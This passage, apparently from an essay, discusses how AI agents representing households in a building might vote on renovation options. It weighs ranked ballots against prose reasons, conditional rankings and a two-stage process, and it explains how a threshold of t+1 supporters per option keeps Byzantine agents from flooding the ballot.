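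But a ranking discards the household's reasons. If six households rank the pipes last because they believe the pipes will hold for another thirty years, nobody who sees only the ballots can correct that belief. *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (2026) argues that people form preferences about the features of things rather than the things themselves. An agent that knows only that a household ranked insulation first might not be able to judge a new plan for it, but it would help to know that the household wants lower heating bills.

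Structured ballots can include only a few conditions, because each yes-or-no condition doubles the number of rankings. An agent could submit one ranking to use if the insulation stays under budget and another to use if it doesn't, but three conditions would require eight rankings. It is usually easier to get the quotes first and vote afterwards.

The building could use both kinds of ballot at different stages. The agents would first describe their households' wishes in prose and suggest options. Once the group had settled the list of options and checked the main facts, each agent would submit a ranking with its reasons attached, and only the ranking would count. If the ranking and reasons seemed to conflict, the counter would ask the agent to confirm its ranking before anyone saw the totals. A Byzantine agent would gain nothing from being asked, since it could already have submitted any ranking.

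Structured votes can also make prose easier to interpret. When Blair and colleagues had people's votes on statements about the same topic, they could keep only the embedding features that mattered to those votes. In their example about religion and politics, the text with the same stance then scored 0.99 for similarity, and the one with the reversed stance scored −0.74.

Somebody still has to decide which suggestions go on the list. To stop hostile agents from filling it with options, the group could require t + 1 supporters for each new option, so that at least one supporter is not Byzantine. With t set at six, a suggestion would need support from seven of the nineteen agents, so a sound idea that only six households supported would not reach the vote.
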